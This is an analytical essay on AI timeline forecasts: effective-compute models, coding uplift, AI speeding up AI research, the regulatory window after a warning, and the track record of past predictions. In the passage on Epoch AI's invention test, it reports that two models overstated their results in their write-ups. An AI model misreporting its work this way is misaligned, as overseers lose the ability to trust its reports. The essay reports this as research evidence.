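The AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 method with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model projects effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) from the supply of chips, researchers and AI labor. As AI takes over more coding and research, algorithms improve faster, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. To estimate when the Automated Coder, the project's milestone for coding AI, will arrive, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute it corresponds to.

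The AI Futures Project initially used METR's time horizons to set the amount of effective compute required. It estimated how the horizon rises with effective compute, chose a horizon that would be long enough, and calculated the compute needed to reach it. A reader of the project's blog objected that the shape of the curve proves little because the horizon has no natural unit, and redefining the axis could make almost any growth look like a straight line. The reader also noted that METR gives AI agents a fixed computing budget for each problem, and that research on larger budgets has found diminishing returns.

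The project conceded much of this in its August 2026 revision. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that no one knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about the curve's shape. The revision therefore added two other ways to set the required compute:

- **Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters estimate its current value and growth rate, and the model works out when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks.
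- **Revenue** of the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect a company to have when it reaches the milestone.

Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results. They prefer uplift because they have a clearer idea of what its value will be at the milestone. A company can sell many subscriptions without being close to automating its engineers, and its revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power it reserves for customers.

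### The uplift calculation in full

The project also published a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the gain above one. If U₀ is today's uplift and d the doubling time,

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

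| Change to the inputs | Doublings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None (2x now, 20x needed, five months) | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |

The lower starting values come from a METR study published in February 2026, which measured a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks the study understated the speedup, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, since they might have to work without it. The 4x comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overrate their own speedup. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment that falls between the two.

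A small gain is especially hard to extrapolate from. An engineer would barely notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x in a working day, but the gain being doubled is five times as large at 1.2x, which moves the projected date by almost a year. Dating the METR figures to February instead of August would bring both projected dates forward by six months.

The doubling time has even weaker support. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend when staff answered. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The estimated growth rate is still right if staff exaggerate the gain by a constant proportion,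 but it is too high if they have become more enthusiastic as the tools became famous.

The 20x is also a guess. The full model implies 32x at the milestone, but the forecasters lowered it to 20x because an AI that can do engineers' work may still do some of it less efficiently than they would.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in the year since it released the model. The table shows the median dates forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead.

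| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first move mainly to METR's new task suite and the results for new models. Both forecasters had assumed horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. If horizons simply doubled every four months, this lower requirement alone would bring his forecast forward by about six months.

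The August change was smaller. Kokotajlo found it striking that his three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement should reassure readers only a little, because one person chose the inputs to all three and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The authors admitted that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

The medians also don't show how unsure the three were in August. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which included extra time for flaws in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland had made a similar allowance in 2025, preferring 2030 for the superhuman coder to the model's date of December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

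Three months later, Lifland's view had changed completely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. The chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

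The team now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's new date for it is earlier than the August date for the Automated Coder, which is a lower bar. The team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

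Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations to reach these dates. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027. They also reran the AI Futures Model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027.

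That last result deserves less weight than the others. The filter keeps only the small share of futures in which everything moves fast, and they come from a model that had just failed to predict the present. If METR's estimate is too high, these are the wrong futures to keep. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine whether the estimate is too high.

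Zvi accepts the direction of the revision in his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. His lower confidence seems reasonable, given that one report moved the forecast by about three years.

### What "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves out

Since August, the project has forecast dates on the assumption that development proceeds at full technical speed, or with "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in the November version's wording. These dates suit an estimate of the window because that estimate accounts for regulation separately.

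But the condition also leaves out delays that have nothing to do with law. Investors might refuse to pay for the next generation of data centers. AI companies might agree to slow down, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has urged. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A shortage of money or a voluntary slowdown would delay the technology and keep the window open longer, since neither is a binding rule.

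Planners therefore need to include those delays in their estimates while still excluding legal ones. Suppose the chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2028 is 60% at full speed and 30% if companies slow down voluntarily or run short of money. If the chance of such a slowdown is 20%, planners should use 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%.

### Easy-to-check tasks and messy work

Every method so far relies at some point on benchmark scores or on what staff say about their own productivity. Benchmarks favor tasks with a clear right answer, and companies can train models on such tasks directly. But in much real work, the goal may be vague or change halfway, other people are involved, and success can take months to judge.

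Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates how much the 50% horizon depends on the type of task. On software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check, the horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 18 months of progress, so a forecaster who looks only at the most impressive demonstrations could predict dates that are far too early.

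Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a much larger gap. It uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80% horizon on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. The 129-day trend would have reached almost exactly that length in late November, so Naam is criticizing the same extrapolation worked through above.

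Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, while an expert who knows the project might take a tenth as long. Dividing 33 by 10 leaves about three, close to Redwood Research's factor, although ten is the top of the estimated range and Redwood Research used a 50% success rate. The correction doesn't remove the remaining difficulty. If the goal is to replace a company's own engineers, tasks should be measured by how long those engineers take, and a month of their work could be a much longer task on METR's scale.

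Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast. METR's original paper scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and unclear success, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others. Redwood Research doesn't think the gap with company work is growing quickly. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. That evidence covers only four months at one company, but it measures the work that forecasters want to predict, whereas even METR's messy tasks could be scored by a computer.

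METR's November tests included tasks that call for more judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rated evaluation design "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Ratings like these can show improvement, but they don't provide a doubling time to extrapolate.

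METR has tried to measure how well AI does open-ended research by finding the budget at which an AI and a human get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI gets more improvement for the money. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, six models had break-even budgets between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Forecasters could extrapolate a trend from repeated measurements, but one round gives only a starting point.

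Until then, we can gauge the size of the disagreement by applying the horizon formula to Naam's number. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a 167-hour work month takes 9.3 doublings. If AI improves at company work as fast as it does on METR's benchmark, with the horizon doubling every 129 days, it reaches month-long tasks at 80% reliability in early 2030. If it improves half as fast, it reaches them in spring 2033.

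## Judging how far AI will speed up AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research. Better AI could speed up that research, which would in turn produce better AI. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Every projection in the last section includes a guess about how strong the loop is. Its strength matters even more for regulation, because it determines how long governments would have to act after an AI system first alarms them.

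### When progress quickens and when it fades

Two things work against the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, so they may have to wait for computing power however fast they come up with ideas.

Progress keeps quickening if each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research by more than it adds to the work needed for the next doubling. As an equation:

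next doubling time = last doubling time × (b / a)

Here *a* is the factor by which a doubling speeds up research, and *b* is the factor by which the work needed for the next doubling grows. A shortage of computing power lowers *a*, and harder ideas raise *b*. The threshold is where *a* equals *b*.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. The table shows what happens on each side of the threshold.

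| | a | b | First three doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months | 4.5 years |
| At the threshold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| Below the threshold | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 15 and 19 months | 33 years |

The curve in the last section on which each doubling took 10% less time assumed, in effect, that b/a is 0.9.

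Above the threshold, the equation, like that curve, reaches infinity at a finite date, which can't happen in reality. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that date. Nobody knows where the bend would come. A loop that fades after three doublings would give an eightfold gain, and one that fades after ten would give roughly a thousandfold gain, but the two could look the same at the start.

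A measured speedup doesn't show which side of the threshold we are on, either. A company that gives its researchers a good AI assistant may double its pace once and then stay there. We could conclude that a is larger than b only if the pace kept rising because of improvements the faster research produced.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Some parts of a research project don't speed up when researchers work faster. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort at the company, and that computing power may hold progress back more as other obstacles shrink.

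Anthropic estimated that for AI progress as a whole to go twice as fast, researchers would have to speed up by about ten times the uplift it was observing, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that about 5x would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x.

A fairly small disagreement can produce answers this far apart. Suppose a fixed share of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, and AI speeds up everything else. Then a 5x speedup is enough to double the rate of progress if experiments take up 38% of the time, 8x if they take up 43%, and 40x if they take up 49%. I doubt anyone knows that share to within ten percentage points, and AI might also change it by designing cheaper experiments or learning more from each one.

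Staff estimates of their own speed are no more reliable. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, instead bases an estimate on the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is worth as much as before, the gain in a researcher's output is above 2x in every standard economic model Kwa tried.

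### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents finish tasks from its researchers without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

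These are real tasks, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could raise the rate, as researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, or lower it, as they come to trust agents with harder work.

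People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. The researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas.

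OpenAI also asked 101 staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is worth a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it made staff weigh their agents against colleagues, and the resulting estimate is far below 12x.

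The effect on OpenAI's models looks smaller still. Each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Yet the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The newer rate is 17% higher. Most of the extra agent work is too recent to have affected a finished model, so the index may later show a larger effect.

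Anthropic measures how much of its research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company uses Slack messages and other work records to place each kind of work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At the fifth level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any area.

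Anthropic's own models supply the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check its work.

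METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. This estimate is more useful here because it is based on improvement in the models, comparing the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 with their growth over the preceding 19 months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reports.

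There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The evidence supports the view that a loop is already running at Anthropic, but there is too little evidence to say whether a is larger than b.

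### Tests of whether AI can do the inventing

AI has become very good at research tasks with a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Producing a new result is a different skill, which two studies from 2026 tested directly.

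In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. It let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already seen the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

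*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question. They did all the engineering without help, but each paper's original authors graded the result and rejected it.

One study covers only a single invention and the other only two papers, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. The studies' agreement is still informative. In both, the agents could build and run experiments but didn't come up with anything worthwhile. OpenAI's researchers describe the same weakness when they say agents lack research taste.

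That weakness may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A loop also doesn't need AI to have the ideas. If people have more ideas than they have time to test, agents that only do the engineering could speed up progress a good deal.

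### Why informed people still disagree

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, began 2026 expecting superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. By November 2026, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

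How well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in AI research depends on how easy it is to check an answer. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, so a model can try thousands of approaches and learn from each. A new training method may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. Epoch AI's test counts somewhat against Patel, since the models had a measurable target and money for experiments and still fell far short. But many people also thought AI was far from doing original mathematics shortly before it did.

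The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Anyone who quotes Erdil as a skeptic should quote both numbers, because a one-in-five chance of that within little more than two years is a serious matter for a legislature.

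The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about AI research in November and December 2025. The survey didn't ask when AI would automate research, but the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers two factors that bear on it. On a set of very hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so the panel's miss may be less dramatic than it looks, but the panel still erred in the usual direction, by underestimating progress.

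The experts also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Better chips will get more computation from each gigawatt, but if experiments are the main constraint, AI can't remove that constraint as quickly as it can write code.

Genewein and colleagues discuss several more obstacles. High-quality training data could run out, though models may be able to learn from data they generate themselves. More capable systems might need much more computing power to run. Investment might grow more slowly than it has recently, the current approach to building AI might reach its limits by the end of the decade, and some tasks might still need people, which would slow down everything else. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing power at Anthropic and found no significant ones for the next 12 months.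 But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the finding.

### How long after the warning

Suppose a system appears that convinces most governments that AI has become dangerous. How long would they have before companies built systems far beyond it? Genewein and colleagues' growth figures allow a rough answer. Over the past decade, better hardware has multiplied effective compute by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5, and better algorithms by 3. Together that makes about 11 a year. If "far beyond" means a thousand times the effective compute, the gap depends on how much AI speeds up the algorithms:

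| Progress in algorithms | Gap between the warning and systems far beyond it |
|---|---|
| Stops completely | 5.2 years |
| Continues at the past decade's rate | 2.9 years |
| 3.2 times as fast, which doubles the overall pace | 17 months |
| 11 times as fast | 6 months |

The choice of a thousandfold is arbitrary, but a different choice would change all four gaps in proportion. The 17-month row matches METR's estimate for Anthropic if benchmark scores rise in step with effective compute. A five-year gap requires new ideas to stop coming while spending keeps growing, or both to slow. A six-month gap requires a much stronger feedback loop than anyone has measured.

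A government with five years between the warning and the most dangerous systems could investigate, pass a law, set up an agency and correct its first mistakes, but one with six months could use only the powers and staff it already had. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first safety plans would come at least a year after enactment. People who expect a shocking demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", to bring about regulation are therefore also assuming that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will be fairly weak.

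Governments may not get the whole gap to act, because a company could see the warning before they do. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased when METR examined them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

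METR published that judgment on November 5, almost four months later. That delay would hardly matter if the gap were five years, but if the gap were six months, it would leave governments a little over two months.

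## Checking how past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, so anyone choosing between them will want to know whose earlier forecasts came true. To check, we need a criterion fixed in advance, a deadline, a stated probability and a record of what happened. Most public statements about AI lack at least one of these.

### Scoring a forecast

A common measure is the Brier score:

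score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, and a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong scores 1.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores on the question are 0.84 and 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

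The outcome of one question proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. With many questions, we can check calibration if the forecaster gave probabilities. About a fifth of the events they called 20% likely should have happened. The annual State of AI Report (2026) graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is impressive depends on how likely the events looked beforehand.

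A forecast's grade depends just as much on the criterion used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a fair test of Hinton's advice, but it doesn't settle whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

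Nobody can properly score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet. If a forecaster's median is 2047 and AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, the forecaster may have given that a 15% chance, and a single event can't show whether 15% was accurate. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The partial record is lopsided because, until AGI arrives, a predicted date can be proven wrong only by being too early. A 1970 forecast of AGI in 1980 has failed, but a 1970 forecast of AGI in 2200 may be far too late and nobody can show it yet. Any list of failed AGI predictions will therefore contain only ones that were too early.

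Near-term questions can partly substitute for questions about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can predict the best score on a named benchmark by the end of next year, the longest task an AI will complete, AI companies' revenue, or whether an AI will solve a particular open problem. The outcomes show how well a forecaster judged the pace of progress, but not whether the forecaster knows how much more progress AGI requires.

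### The early predictions

Some founders of AI research expected human-level machines within their own careers. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

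In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the median expert's answer for a survey. If a prediction was about a weaker or stronger form of AI, he kept its date unchanged, because there were about as many weaker forms as stronger ones.

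The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This is a reason to doubt such dates. If people in 1965 and 2005 both expected AI in about twenty years, they were probably not responding much to evidence.

The pair also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. People still cite this finding, but it comes from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data never recorded who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or a trend, for example. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided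 the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Forecaster | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ. AGI researchers may have expected AGI soon because they knew more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group moves the median forecast about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade.

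Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall in that range by chance, so the claim has little support.

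The early record also looks more optimistic than the debate was. Before the 1990s, nobody in the data expected AI to take more than fifty years, but *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier write-up of the same research, explains that many doubters at the time called AI impossible. Because they gave no date, the comparison left them out.

### Forecasts since 2022 have mostly been too slow

Recent errors mostly run the other way. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament measured the size of such surprises. Besides the olympiad, participants forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

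| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raise all four scores at once, so the forecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

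The institute's later panel, LEAP, made similar errors. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest one reason for the errors. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from a best result of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's 3.1-hour result for Mythos Preview came out before the survey closed.

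That question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but the medians are almost certainly too low. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year, the horizon would have to double every 216 days, almost exactly METR's original seven-month pace. At the more recent 129-day pace, it would reach 5.9 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

Todd's account of his earlier mistakes fits this explanation. He often put his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

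Some forecasters did much better. Early in 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
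| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers were close on most benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold within a year.

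### The open problem that was due in 2054

The largest recent forecasting error is in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. They took 88 hours, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

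The same survey's median date for machines that beat people at *every* task was 2042, twelve years before its median for this one task. Researchers who had worked out both dates together probably wouldn't have given those answers, which is a reason to treat each date as a quick impression.

Todd had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advance, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts.

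Aidan McLau forecast a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and the same collection marks this forecast as false. That marking is correct by the usual rules, and the Brier score is 0.36. But the event happened about nine months after the end of 2025, while the surveyed researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. For planning, how far a forecast was from the event matters more than whether it was marked true or false, so a useful record should include both.

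### How company leaders compare

In Todd's 18-month comparison, company leaders were the only group that mostly expected progress sooner than it came. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less.

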